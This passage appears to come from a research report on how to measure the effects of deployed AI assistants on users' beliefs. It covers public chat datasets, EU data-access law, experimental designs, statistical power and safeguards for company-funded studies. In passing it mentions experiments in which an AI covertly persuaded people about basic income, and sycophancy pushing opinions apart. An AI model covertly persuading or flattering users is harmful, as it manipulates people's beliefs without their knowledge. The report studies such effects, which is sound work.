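Eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income had an effect of 0.034 SD, less than a sixth of this.

The MIT trial also depended on OpenAI, much as the 2020 election study depended on Meta. OpenAI provided the product, and its employees were among the authors.

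### Public and donated conversations

WildChat is one of several collections of AI conversations that anyone can study without asking an AI company. Researchers offered free access to OpenAI's models through a website, and in return users agreed to let them publish the conversations. The first full version contains about a million conversations. Another large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes mainly from a site where people try out and compare models.

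Researchers can read the full text of these conversations, check every label and repeat each other's work. If they suspect that a question has produced nonsense, as with the Oxford question, they can read the conversations to find out. WildChat also includes scrambled internet addresses, which let researchers link some conversations by the same person.

A weakness of these collections is that people who visit a research website for free access, or to test a new model, may have different interests from people who use ChatGPT every day. Participants also know that strangers may read what they write, which could discourage them from discussing their health or politics. Anthropic's partners had trouble moving from WildChat to Claude data, which suggests that the difference is large enough to affect results. The collections also don't include surveys of what users believed.

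Donated conversations can solve the last problem. ChatGPT users can download their history, and EU data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Researchers could survey people, ask them to donate their history three months later, and then survey them again. This would provide the full text of the conversations, a record over time, and two measures of each person's beliefs. The Anthropic pilot had none of these. Researchers already use donated data to study TikTok and YouTube, and the companies do not choose which researchers can do so.

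However, few people are likely to hand over such records, and those who do may delete the conversations they find embarrassing. The conversations may also contain details about friends or relatives who never agreed to take part.

Political conversations would also be scarce. If 500 donors each have 40 conversations a month, three months of their histories will contain 60,000 conversations. If 0.5% of these are about politics, there will be 300, spread over many issues. And because the donors chose what to ask, a link between their conversations and their beliefs could run in either direction. A person who is losing faith in vaccines may ask about side effects more often, whatever the assistant replies.

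### Access under EU law

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, may give researchers access to data even when a company doesn't want to share it. The law places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the first time it had applied these duties to an AI assistant (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

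Reports differed on when the duties begin. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) puts the start at the end of November, and The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* puts it at the end of December. The European Commission's page gives the services four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027".

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that Article 40 of the Digital Services Act creates two kinds of data access. One, under Article 40(12), lets researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, obtain data that is already public on the service. This is useful for studying social networks, where many posts are public, but it will probably reveal little about conversations with ChatGPT, which are private.

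Under Article 40(4), only vetted researchers can get access to non-public data. To qualify, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they need the data for their project and can keep it secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge.

The project has to help people understand the "systemic risks" that the law lists, or judge what the company is doing about them. These risks include effects on elections, public health and public security. A study of whether ChatGPT misleads voters should therefore qualify, but one about its influence on people's taste in music probably would not.

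A regulator decides who gets access. For ChatGPT this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's EU business is established there. Researchers can also apply through the regulator in their own EU country, which makes a first assessment and passes it to the Irish regulator. If the Irish regulator approves the project, it sends OpenAI a formal request for the data.

OpenAI then has 15 days to object, arguing either that it does not have the data or that handing it over would seriously endanger the security of the service or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides whether to accept the change. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, also lists proportionality among the safeguards.

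Under Article 40 of the EU law, a company can contest a request but can't veto it, because it would have to convince a regulator. When Meta kept the number of minutes people spent on its platforms out of the 2020 papers, the academics had nobody to appeal to. OpenAI might well claim trade secrets over how it trains ChatGPT or the hidden instructions it gives the chatbot, and researchers studying slanted answers would want to examine both.

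It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of EU users of its search function at 159.1 million, but ChatGPT has more users there, and many conversations involve no web search. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can investigate the designated services and "any related system".

Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not seem to separate search from the rest of ChatGPT. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. But they point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its private messages, so a designation does not always cover everything a product does.

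Even before the decision, the legal scholars Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of the two kinds of service. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, finds the Commission's choice defensible because many people use ChatGPT as a search engine, but notes that lawmakers had in mind services that distribute other people's content. An assistant also generates its own content. Mast was commenting two days after the announcement, before the Commission had published the decision itself.

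The scope of Article 40 could decide whether it is useful for research on beliefs. If the article covers only search, researchers might see which news sites ChatGPT cites about an election, but not a long conversation in which it discusses a voter's doubts without searching the web. AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. But nobody has yet tested the law on private conversations with an assistant, where privacy objections will be much stronger.

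Mast expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with similar search functions under the same rules once they have enough users. Until then, a vetted researcher could compare ChatGPT's data with Google Search's, but would have no equivalent right to data about Claude.

Even interpreted generously, Article 40 would not let researchers run an experiment, because it obliges a company to provide data but not to change its product for a random half of its users. If researchers also surveyed users, they could find that people who discuss immigration with ChatGPT hold different views from those who don't, but they would not know whether ChatGPT had caused the difference.

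Outside researchers may be able to use experiments that a company has already run. The Commission's 2025 rules implementing Article 40 include the results of A/B tests among the data that researchers can request. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares how they behave. If OpenAI had tested a more agreeable ChatGPT in this way, a vetted researcher could ask how the change affected conversations about politics. The records would probably include how long people stayed and whether they came back, which companies usually measure. But the researcher could not find out afterwards what users had believed unless OpenAI had also asked them.

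## Which study designs could measure the effect of a deployed assistant?

Usage records can show what people ask an assistant, but not what they would have believed without it. To estimate that, researchers have to compare people whose exposure to the assistant differs by chance, or as close to chance as circumstances allow. The table compares six ways to do this.

| Design | What it estimates | Must the company agree? | Main bias |
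|---|---|---|---|
| Pay users to abstain | Effect of stopping for a while | No | People switch to other AI products, and earlier influence may remain |
| Give non-users access | Effect of starting | No | Remaining non-users are unusual, and some of the control group start anyway |
| Randomise users between versions of the real product | Effect of the difference between the versions | Usually | Any effect that the versions share cancels out |
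| Build an assistant | Effect of a known change to that assistant | No | Paid volunteers may not use it as they would their own |
| Randomise whole groups or regions | Effect on a community, including some interference | Yes for regions, often not for schools | With few groups, chance differences between them are large |
| Use a natural experiment | Effect of an outage, ban or update on the people it reached | No | Other events happen at the same time, and people get round bans |

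### Choosing the comparison

Suppose researchers randomly divide people into four groups and later ask them 100 factual questions about vaccines. On average, people with no assistant get 60 right, people with last year's version of an assistant get 64, people with the current version get 66, and people with a rival's assistant get 69. The current version raised accuracy by 6 points compared with no assistant and by 2 compared with last year's version, but lowered it by 3 compared with the rival's assistant.

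The company could advertise the 6 points and a critic could publicise the loss of 3, and both would be right. A school deciding whether to allow assistants needs a comparison with no assistant. A regulator checking whether an update did harm needs a comparison with the earlier version, and a library choosing which assistant to install needs one with the rival. Researchers should therefore specify the comparison in their registered plan.

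A group with no assistant is hard to create because people who agree to give up ChatGPT can open Gemini instead, and the study would then compare two products. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had participants install a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites. The extension also checked the list of recent conversations in each participant's ChatGPT account, which includes conversations on phones. The researchers had to rely on what participants told them about using other companies' AI apps on their phones.

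Blocking assistants still leaves AI in ordinary search. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, found that Google showed an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, for about 42% of the searches they recorded. Their extension hides these summaries, and researchers could combine it with a tool that blocks assistants. Leaving the summaries in gives a realistic estimate of the effect of quitting assistants, because people who quit today still see them. Hiding them comes closer to measuring the effect of AI as a whole.

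Some trials, such as the one by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, have no group without AI. Loneliness fell slightly during that trial, but Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that holidays or the time of year could explain the fall. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoided this problem by giving people either Replika, a companion chatbot, or a different daily task. Both groups took part over the same weeks, so the season could not explain a difference between them.

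### Paying people to stop, or helping them start

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to avoid AI for either 14 days or one day, and paid them at a rate of $40 a week. They took the control group's short break from the 2020 deactivation experiment, where Allcott and colleagues used it so that the two groups' experiences would differ only in length and payment. This makes dropout rates less likely to differ between the groups, and participants less likely to guess which answers the researchers hope for.

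Dropout was uneven this time despite the short break. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The difference in pay may be the reason, since people in the 14-day group could earn $80 for abstaining and those in the one-day group only $5.71.

Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives or colleagues for help instead. The researchers did not measure political beliefs, but a similar study could easily add questions about them. It would then compare what people learn from an assistant with what they learn from whatever replaces it.

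Abstaining from an assistant may not undo its earlier effects on someone's beliefs. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm changed people's views, but switching it off did not change them back. If assistants work the same way, studies that pay people to stop using them will underestimate the effect of starting to use them.

To estimate the effect of starting to use an assistant, researchers need people who do not yet use one. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, offered 832 recipients in rural Rwanda access through WhatsApp to a chatbot based on ChatGPT. Recipients could ask it anything, and between November 2025 and April 2026 they sent it 21,000 messages on subjects such as market prices, family conflicts and sick children. A charity could turn such an offer into an experiment by randomizing who receives it first.

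Where free assistants are already available, researchers can only encourage people to start using them. Suppose 60% of the people they encourage do so, along with 20% of the control group. The encouragement then raises use by 40 percentage points, so an effect of 0.10 SD on those who start because of it would produce a 0.04 SD difference between the groups. Detecting a difference of 0.04 SD takes about six times as many people as detecting one of 0.10 SD. Zhao and colleagues point out that such experiments will become harder as the number of non-users shrinks. Those who remain may also have firm reasons for avoiding AI.

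### Changing the assistant or building one

With the company's help, researchers can give randomly chosen users different versions of the real product and survey them afterwards. The road-charge trial used this design, which most clearly shows the effect of a particular change, such as a new model or a different instruction.

Outside researchers can sometimes randomly assign people to different versions of a product without the company's permission. Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned 1,065 people to ordinary Google Search, a version without AI Overviews, or Google's conversational AI Mode. When their browser extension removed an Overview, it moved the other results up, and participants generally did not realise what the experiment had changed. For searches that would trigger an Overview, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible.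 Their satisfaction with the search results did not change.

The AI Mode group was less successful because many people left it and others installed extensions to get around the redirection, so the researchers treat its results as exploratory. A study that forces people onto an unfamiliar assistant could have the same problems. In Mobile Dev Memo's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, the researchers say the best approach would have been an experiment with Google on millions of users, but they lacked that access.

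Comparing versions of an assistant can miss most of its effect. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which 992 people talked with an AI model about relationships on five consecutive days. The model used personal information about the participants in two of the three groups. People's views of the AI's usefulness and their closeness to it changed over the five days, but this depended more on repeated use than on whether the model used personal information. Reporting only the differences between versions would have left out the larger change. However, the experiment had no group without AI, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering similar survey questions every day.

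Researchers who build their own assistant can keep its instructions fixed and record every conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez and colleagues kept the persuasive instruction unchanged after the treatment began. They could not have ensured this with a company's product, which the company may change at any time. However, people may use a researcher's assistant differently from one they chose themselves.

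A purpose-built assistant also allows a more specific comparison. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 California voters either the official guide to the state's 2024 ballot measures or a chatbot that drew its answers from that guide. Both groups had the same information, so the experiment tested the effect of getting it through conversation.

### How many people does a study need?

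For two equal groups and an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the number of people in each group is about

*n* = 15.7 × (1 − *R*²) ÷ *d*²,

where *d* is the effect in SDs and *R*² is the share of the variation in final answers that earlier measurements explain. (The 15.7 is 2 × 2.8², with the same 2.8 standard errors as in the road-charge example.)

Take an effect of 0.034 SD, the size of the covert effect on views of basic income. With no earlier measurements, *R*² is zero and each group needs

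15.7 ÷ 0.034² = about 13,600 people.

Most of the differences between people's final answers were there before the study began. If researchers ask the same questions in advance, they can adjust for these differences. When the earlier answers explain 80% of the variation, each group needs

13,600 × 0.2 = about 2,700 people.

This is realistic for a stable attitude that researchers measure several times. Velez and colleagues used six earlier measurements of views on basic income. Without them, 2,566 respondents would have given a standard error of about 0.04 SD. The actual standard error was 0.018 SD, which implies that only about 20% of the variation remained unexplained ((0.018 ÷ 0.04)²). Earlier measurements help less in a study of a rumour that begins in election week, because nobody had a view on it beforehand.

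Even with these measurements, the experiment had a minimum detectable effect of

2.8 × 0.018 = 0.05 SD,

or about 0.045 SD under the one-sided test that the researchers had registered. Both figures are larger than the effect they found. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, an identical experiment would give a significant result in an ordinary two-sided test slightly less than half the time.

To raise the chance to 80%, the researchers would need about 5,600 people in the final survey. Since 81% responded, they would have to start with about 7,000. They sent nearly 5 million emails to recruit 3,160 participants, so at the same rate they would have to send 11 million. The voter files of the three states they recruited from contain 12.1 million usable addresses.

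Most trials of assistants are designed to detect much larger effects. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample around an effect of 0.3 SD, as did Akbulut and colleagues. All else equal, detecting an effect of 0.034 SD takes about 78 times as many people. A null result on political beliefs from a trial planned around 0.3 SD would therefore be weak evidence that an assistant has no influence.

Researchers can also save money by making the groups different sizes. Allcott and colleagues put only 27% of participants in the group that left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, because each person in that group cost more than one in the control group.

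### Randomising whole groups

Researchers can reduce interference by giving everyone in a town, school or class the same treatment.

Some education trials already randomise whole courses or classrooms. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) randomised courses so that all students in a course had equal access to its AI tools. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes an eight-week trial of Google's Gemini with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools. The trial randomised 48 mathematics classrooms, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Both trials measured learning, but researchers could use the same design to measure students' beliefs about vaccines or climate change.

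The disadvantage is that people in the same group tend to resemble each other, so each additional person provides less new information. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the within-group correlation, which is the share of all variation that lies between groups. For groups of *m* people with a correlation of ρ, researchers have to multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.02, this comes to

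1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98.

Even this slight resemblance nearly doubles the sample needed for each version, from 2,700 people to about 5,350, or 107 groups of 50.

Large groups lose much more information. If researchers survey 10,000 people in a city and the correlation is again 0.02, the multiplier is about 201, so the 10,000 people provide only as much information as about 50 unrelated ones. Surveying more people in each city barely helps, and the researchers would need at least 54 cities for each version. A company could not test two versions this way by assigning them to different US states, because there are only 50 states.

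If there are enough groups, researchers can also measure interference directly. Suppose a company gives a new version of its assistant to half the users in some towns and to nobody in others. If users with the old version differ between the two kinds of town, the difference should come from their neighbours' use of the new one. Only the company could arrange this for its own product.

Schools are easier to persuade to take part if they all eventually get the assistant. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) proposes a stepped-wedge design as an alternative, in which schools start in several waves and those still waiting serve as the control group. But once the last school has started, no control group remains for measuring long-term effects. Researchers should also be wary of having groups swap treatments halfway through a study of beliefs, because when the control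 period begins, people don't forget what an assistant told them.

### Bans, launches and outages

Sometimes a government or company changes who has access to an assistant for its own reasons, and researchers can compare the people affected with people who weren't. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses this gap to estimate the tool's effect on how people wrote petitions and how the petitions fared.

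The method, called difference-in-differences, would work for beliefs too. Suppose belief in a false claim falls by 5 points in Britain after an assistant launches there, and by 3 points in Australia, which does not have it yet. The estimated effect is a fall of 2 points. This assumes that belief would have fallen equally in both countries without the launch, which would be wrong if, for instance, a British newspaper had just exposed the claim.

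Italy's data protection regulator created another natural experiment when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compares programmers in Italy with those elsewhere. As a placebo test, it repeats the analysis for dates in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when the method should find no effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that programmers' output fell substantially but soon recovered as Italians found ways around the block. A few days without an assistant will not change many beliefs, and news about a ban may itself change what people think of AI.

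When a product is launched everywhere at once, researchers have to find another comparison. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) looks at words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. The researchers used the synthetic control method to estimate how common each word would have become in speech without ChatGPT, by combining other words whose use had followed a similar path before its release. This works only if ChatGPT did not affect the comparison words, so they left out close synonyms and words that ChatGPT over- or underuses. A study of beliefs could compare topics instead of words, but an assistant that makes people more sceptical in general would affect every topic.

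Outages are usually too short to change what people believe, but an outage on election day could show whether voters who lose access to their assistant skip the less familiar contests on the ballot. Model updates last longer, but if every user gets the new model on the same day, researchers can only compare them with users of other assistants.

In all these cases, researchers need survey data on what people believed before the event. They rarely know when an outage or ban is coming, so the survey must already be running.

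### What to measure

A study that measures only whether people move left or right will miss changes in how well informed they are. Researchers should ask about both true and false statements, since an assistant that makes people believe everything would make them more accurate on the true ones. They should also ask how confident people are in their answers. Ash and colleagues found that people using BallotBot were about half as likely as people using the voter guide to be highly confident in a wrong answer.

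Studies also need to test what people know when they can't use the assistant. BallotBot users did 18% better on detailed questions than people with the guide when both groups could consult their assigned source. A week later, without either source, the two groups did equally well. The bot had helped people find answers but not remember them. This difference matters for a study of beliefs, but less for a voter who can consult the bot while filling in a postal ballot.

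A study that covers many topics depends less on the choice of any one topic, and it can detect a slight slant that runs through all of an assistant's answers. Testing each topic separately raises the chance of a false positive, so researchers can preregister the average across all topics as the main outcome. They can also include a few topics that people rarely discuss with assistants, where a large apparent effect would suggest a flaw in the study.

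An assistant can change how widely opinions are spread without changing the average. Sycophancy can push opinions apart, and giving everyone similar answers could bring them together. If half of a group moves from 20 to 35 on a 100-point scale and the other half moves from 80 to 65, the average stays at 50 but the spread halves. With 2,700 people in each group and opinion scores that follow a bell curve, a study could detect a difference of about 5% in the standard deviation.

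Researchers also need to measure different kinds of division separately. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, 2026) reports that AI can push people's positions further apart while making their exchanges more civil. If researchers combined both in a single index of polarisation, the two effects could cancel out.

Behaviour is harder to influence than an answer on a survey, and harder to measure precisely. If turnout is about 70%, a study needs roughly 33,000 people in each group to detect a change of one percentage point, before any adjustment for past voting. Ash and colleagues had about 730 per group and found no clear effect on how people voted, but a sample that size could reliably detect only shifts of about 7 points or more. They also relied on participants' own reports of what they had done. Researchers who match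 participants to public voting records, as Allcott and colleagues did, can at least avoid errors of memory and exaggeration.

Assistants may also change where people turn for advice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which uses the four-week ChatGPT trial, reports that people's preferences about AI support shifted even when they had not chosen it. A study of beliefs could ask people where they would turn for advice about an election, since an assistant that people consult more often has more chances to influence them later.

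### Keeping a study sound for months

Researchers should commit to surveying people again one, three and six months after the treatment, whatever the first results show. Velez and colleagues, for example, cancelled a later survey. Later surveys need larger samples, because effects fade. If 40% of an effect remains, detecting it takes about six times as many people.

Companies will probably update their models during a study that lasts several months. Two versions of GPT-4o differed noticeably in persuasiveness in the large UK experiments, so researchers need to know which version each participant used and when. A cooperating company can provide a dated record of changes to the model and its instructions. Without that record, outside researchers can look for changes by asking the assistant the same questions every day, several times each because the answers vary.

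For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 searches to Google over 40 days and recorded the AI-written answers, which shows that such recording is feasible on a large scale. Fortune (2025) reports on an MIT study of 16 million answers about elections. Chara Podimata, who co-wrote the study, wants researchers to repeat it at every election. Such records can reveal that an assistant has changed, although a test account may not get the same answers as a user with a long history.

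Dropout is most dangerous when it differs between groups. In the abstention experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the gap in completion was 11.7 percentage points, or nearly 14% of those who finished in the 14-day group. If these extra people differed from the rest by a quarter of an SD, they alone would shift the group's average by

0.25 × 0.136 = 0.034 SD.

This is as large as the covert effect on basic income. In that experiment, between 81.2% and 81.3% of each group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the result. All participants had an assistant and earned the same payments, which probably helped keep dropout even.

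Survey answers may also come from an AI model. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, began with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. A language model then checked participants' writing for signs that AI had produced it. Orchinik and Rand preregistered their checks for bots and inattentive participants. If a tenth of the answers came from bots that the treatment did not affect, the measured effect would shrink by a tenth.

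The more serious problem is that real participants may ask the assistant for help with the survey. On a knowledge test, the control group can still use the assistant to look up answers, while people who have agreed to abstain cannot. Users would then seem to have learned facts from the assistant that they had only copied. Time limits make looking up answers harder, and researchers could question some participants by phone to see whether the results differ. They should screen out suspected bots before random assignment, because people who use an assistant every day may start to write like one, and a later check could mistakenly remove more real people from one group than from the other.

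### Combining the designs

A good study would combine several of these designs in one panel. An outside team could recruit 10,000 users of the main assistants and survey them several times before randomly dividing them into three groups. For twelve weeks, one group would use their assistant as usual, one would avoid AI, and one would use a version with a single known change, such as an instruction to include the best opposing argument. If about 81% answered the final survey, each group would have roughly 2,700 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations on stable attitudes.

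The trial would estimate the effect of quitting and the effect of the change against the same control group. Paying the abstaining group $40 a week would cost about $1.6 million, compared with the $20 million that Meta provided for the 2020 study. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to find 625, and at that rate the team would have to screen about 126,000 to fill the trial.

The team would need the companies' cooperation to provide the changed version, unless a browser extension could produce it. If the companies refused, the team could still compare the other two groups and test the change on its own assistant. It could also survey a random part of the control group every week to have measurements from before and after any outage, ban or update. It could use daily test questions to detect when an assistant's answers had changed. A separate trial in schools could measure how beliefs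 spread from users to the people around them.

This combination would still miss effects that take years to build up and effects on people who would never join a study. It would also miss most of the society-wide effect, because that effect reaches all three groups.

A study of this size could also miss rare but serious harm. If none of the 2,700 people in a group developed a dangerous false belief, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,700, or 0.11%. Among a billion users, that would be 1.1 million people.

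## What rules on control, disclosure and consent would make the results credible?

A trial with enough people and the right comparison can still fail to convince readers who distrust the people running it. Capable academics ran the 2020 election study with very large samples, and readers still argue about Meta's part in it. The rules below would let a sceptic check how a result was produced without trusting the company or the researchers. Most are based on failures or successes in earlier studies.

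These rules should also apply to the companies' critics. An advocacy group may use its warnings to raise money, and if it pays for five studies and publishes only the alarming one, it misleads readers as badly as a company that publishes only the flattering one.

### Money and questions

Meta paid for the whole 2020 study, and the academics protected themselves by taking none of its money. Michael Wagner, the study's observer, told Hendrix that researchers in many other countries could not have done this, because they could not have paid for research assistants and a public relations firm. A ban on company money would therefore leave this research to wealthy universities. It would be better for the company to pay a fixed sum, before the study begins, to a body it does not control. That body would choose the researchers and pay them regardless of their findings.

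A company may not want to pay for research it cannot steer, and a fund that hopes for a second payment has a reason to treat the company gently. Paying for several years at once would reduce the second problem. Public money would avoid both, but there is far less of it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues put US federal grants for research on misinformation and disinformation at $267 million over four years. Meta spent that much on research and development roughly every two days in 2024, for a total of $43.8 billion, although most of that presumably went on products. Governments also have their own interests, and the US government has recently been cutting research on misinformation.

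Outsiders should also choose the questions. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, has a project with Meta that gives four labs data on teenage users. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the labs may not request the specific posts that the teenagers saw or shared. Yet Meta's research had found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Even excellent work by the labs could therefore miss a likely source of harm. A study of an assistant would have the same gap if researchers could count conversations about vaccines but not see what the assistant said.

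The company should be able to refuse a question only on legal, privacy, safety or feasibility grounds, and only in writing, so that the researchers can publish the refusal. Outside researchers will sometimes ask for things the data cannot show, and Anthropic's staff had to help their partners rephrase questions for this reason. Company staff can give such advice as long as the team records what it changed and why.

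The team should also draw the sample, using a list of account numbers without names, and compare the sample with the company's totals for all users. This comparison might have revealed much sooner that the Social Science One data left out half of Facebook's US users.

### Review rights and product changes

Meta's power to review the 2020 papers is a good precedent because it was narrow and because the supplements to two of them record how the company used it. Anthropic also disclosed how much it removed from its pilot partners' results, but its staff had the final say on what data to share.

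A contract should list the grounds for review, give the company perhaps 30 days to raise an objection, and treat silence as agreement. The researchers should publish every request, the company's reason for it, and their own answer. An outside arbiter should settle disagreements about privacy. If the two sides disagree about accuracy, the company can publish a reply but cannot change the text.

The contract should also prevent the company from making researchers give up data they have already collected. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete everything they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. A team that has deleted its data cannot run another analysis when a critic asks for one.

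Publishing the requests could reveal the secret the company wants to protect. If the company asks researchers to remove the name of an unreleased feature, they can't print the request word for word. They could instead publish the request's date, the reason for it and the number of words removed, and give the arbiter the full request.

The company should also keep a dated log of changes to its product. Readers of the 2020 chronological-feed paper did not learn about Meta's emergency changes to the feed. A company can also change an assistant without announcing it, by updating the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters or its search tool. The comparison version should stay the same until the last survey.

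Some changes have to be made while a study is running. When Velez and colleagues added features midway through their experiment, they gave them to every group and published the dates (9 and 16 September), so readers can tell which weekly surveys came before and after.

Keeping an old version running for months can be unsafe. If someone discovers that it gives dangerous medical advice, the company has to fix it immediately. It should then make the same change for every group and log it that day. It should also archive the old version so that outsiders can send it questions later without getting a copy of the model. If the assistant searches the web, the archive needs the pages it found at the time, since a new search would return different ones.

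### Rerunning the analysis

The moderators of a Reddit forum released more than 1,500 AI-generated comments that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted there in an experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the comments in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) but could not tell which of the experiment's three AI methods had produced each one, because the release did not label them. So nobody can check from the released comments alone whether the personalised ones were more persuasive than the generic ones.

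Someone outside both the company and the research team should therefore rerun the analysis before publication, starting from the raw logs rather than a cleaned table. Long personal conversations, such as one about a divorce, are hard to anonymise, so the reviewer could work inside the company's secure system, as the 2020 academics did.

A rerun will not catch an error in the data, because the same code will give the same wrong answer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that researchers had no other source against which to check the Social Science One data. Researchers studying an assistant could create one by opening a few hundred test accounts without telling the company which ones, holding conversations on known subjects, and checking whether the company's records match. They could also ask some participants to download their own histories, then check the company's data against them.

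### Deciding in advance what a null result means

Arguments about the 2020 null results began after the results were known. A better preregistration would also state the smallest effect that matters and what the team will conclude if it finds no effect that large.

Suppose a team registers 0.05 SD as the smallest effect that matters, then gets a null result. If the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.04, the team can say that any effect is too small to matter. If it runs from −0.02 to 0.10, they have to say that the study did not settle the question. The covert effect on views of basic income had an interval from about 0 to 0.069, which is inconclusive with a threshold of 0.05 but negligible with a threshold of 0.10.

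A company representative and an outside critic should both sign the statement before anyone sees the outcomes. If they can't agree on a threshold, the team can register each side's number and report the result against both.

Registering a study doesn't show what a company already knows, so the company should have to declare any earlier research on the question. Journals should also avoid judging all research by whether it was registered. Independent researchers often have to reanalyse existing data, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that a strict preference for registered experiments would favour work done with the companies.

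### Publishing the result

A company can suppress a finding by stopping a study, as school districts allege Meta did with Project Mercury, or by never collecting the data. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, four Meta employees alleged to the US Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including about children using its virtual-reality headsets, and that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

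The contract should therefore set a date, perhaps a year after the last survey, when an outside archive will release the main results even if no paper is ready. The 2020 team would have found this deadline hard to meet, because it spent years checking its work, and rushed results contain more mistakes. But a table of the registered outcomes takes much less time to prepare than a finished article, and the team can mark it as preliminary.

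### Declaring ties

Editors and reviewers, as well as authors, should disclose their industry ties. In their survey of social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that editors with recent industry ties had handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor. None of the published articles disclosed this. Of the papers these editors handled, 11% were by their current or recent co-authors. The researchers found no such cases among editors without industry ties.

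Banning everyone with a tie would exclude much of the field's expertise, since nearly all authors with six or more papers in these journals have one. Requiring disclosure would lose less of it. A journal could keep its reviewers anonymous and still print how many of them had ties to the company under study. It could apply the stricter rule only to editors, who should not handle papers about a company that has recently paid them.

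Critics and their funders should fill in the same form. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose a grant from Templeton World Charities, support from the Knight Foundation, and Joseph Bak-Coleman's paid consulting for the United Nations. The Knight Foundation also funded academics in the 2020 study, so it has supported both that research and some of its critics. Velez and colleagues had a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds work on the dangers of advanced AI. The small effect they found is slightly more convincing because a funder worried about AI had no obvious reason to want that result.

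Researchers should also name any AI tools they used. Velez and colleagues say they used such tools in the design, analysis and writing of their study, and they had a Claude model judge whether mentions of basic income sounded natural. Readers would need to know if a study of Claude relied on Claude to score Claude's answers.

### An observer who can publish

Wagner is the best precedent for an independent observer, but he started three months late and had to leave out some findings because of *Science*'s length limit. An observer should start work before the contract is signed and be free to publish at any time and at any length.

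Access to meetings isn't always enough. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's researchers had held anything back, and he told Hendrix that researchers inside such companies need legal protection to speak more openly.

An observer who spends years with a team may also come to like its members and stop asking awkward questions. A second observer, chosen by the company's critics, would reduce this risk. The independent fund should pay both observers, because few people can afford to work unpaid, as Wagner did.

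### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

All these rules help readers trust a result, but that aim can conflict with researchers' duties to the people they study. Researchers can wrong participants by hiding that an assistant may try to persuade them, but disclosing this can change the result.

In January 2012 Facebook hid some posts from the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Some people saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, while two control groups had posts hidden at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, an effect of 0.02 SD. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the result in 2014 as evidence that emotions spread through social networks.

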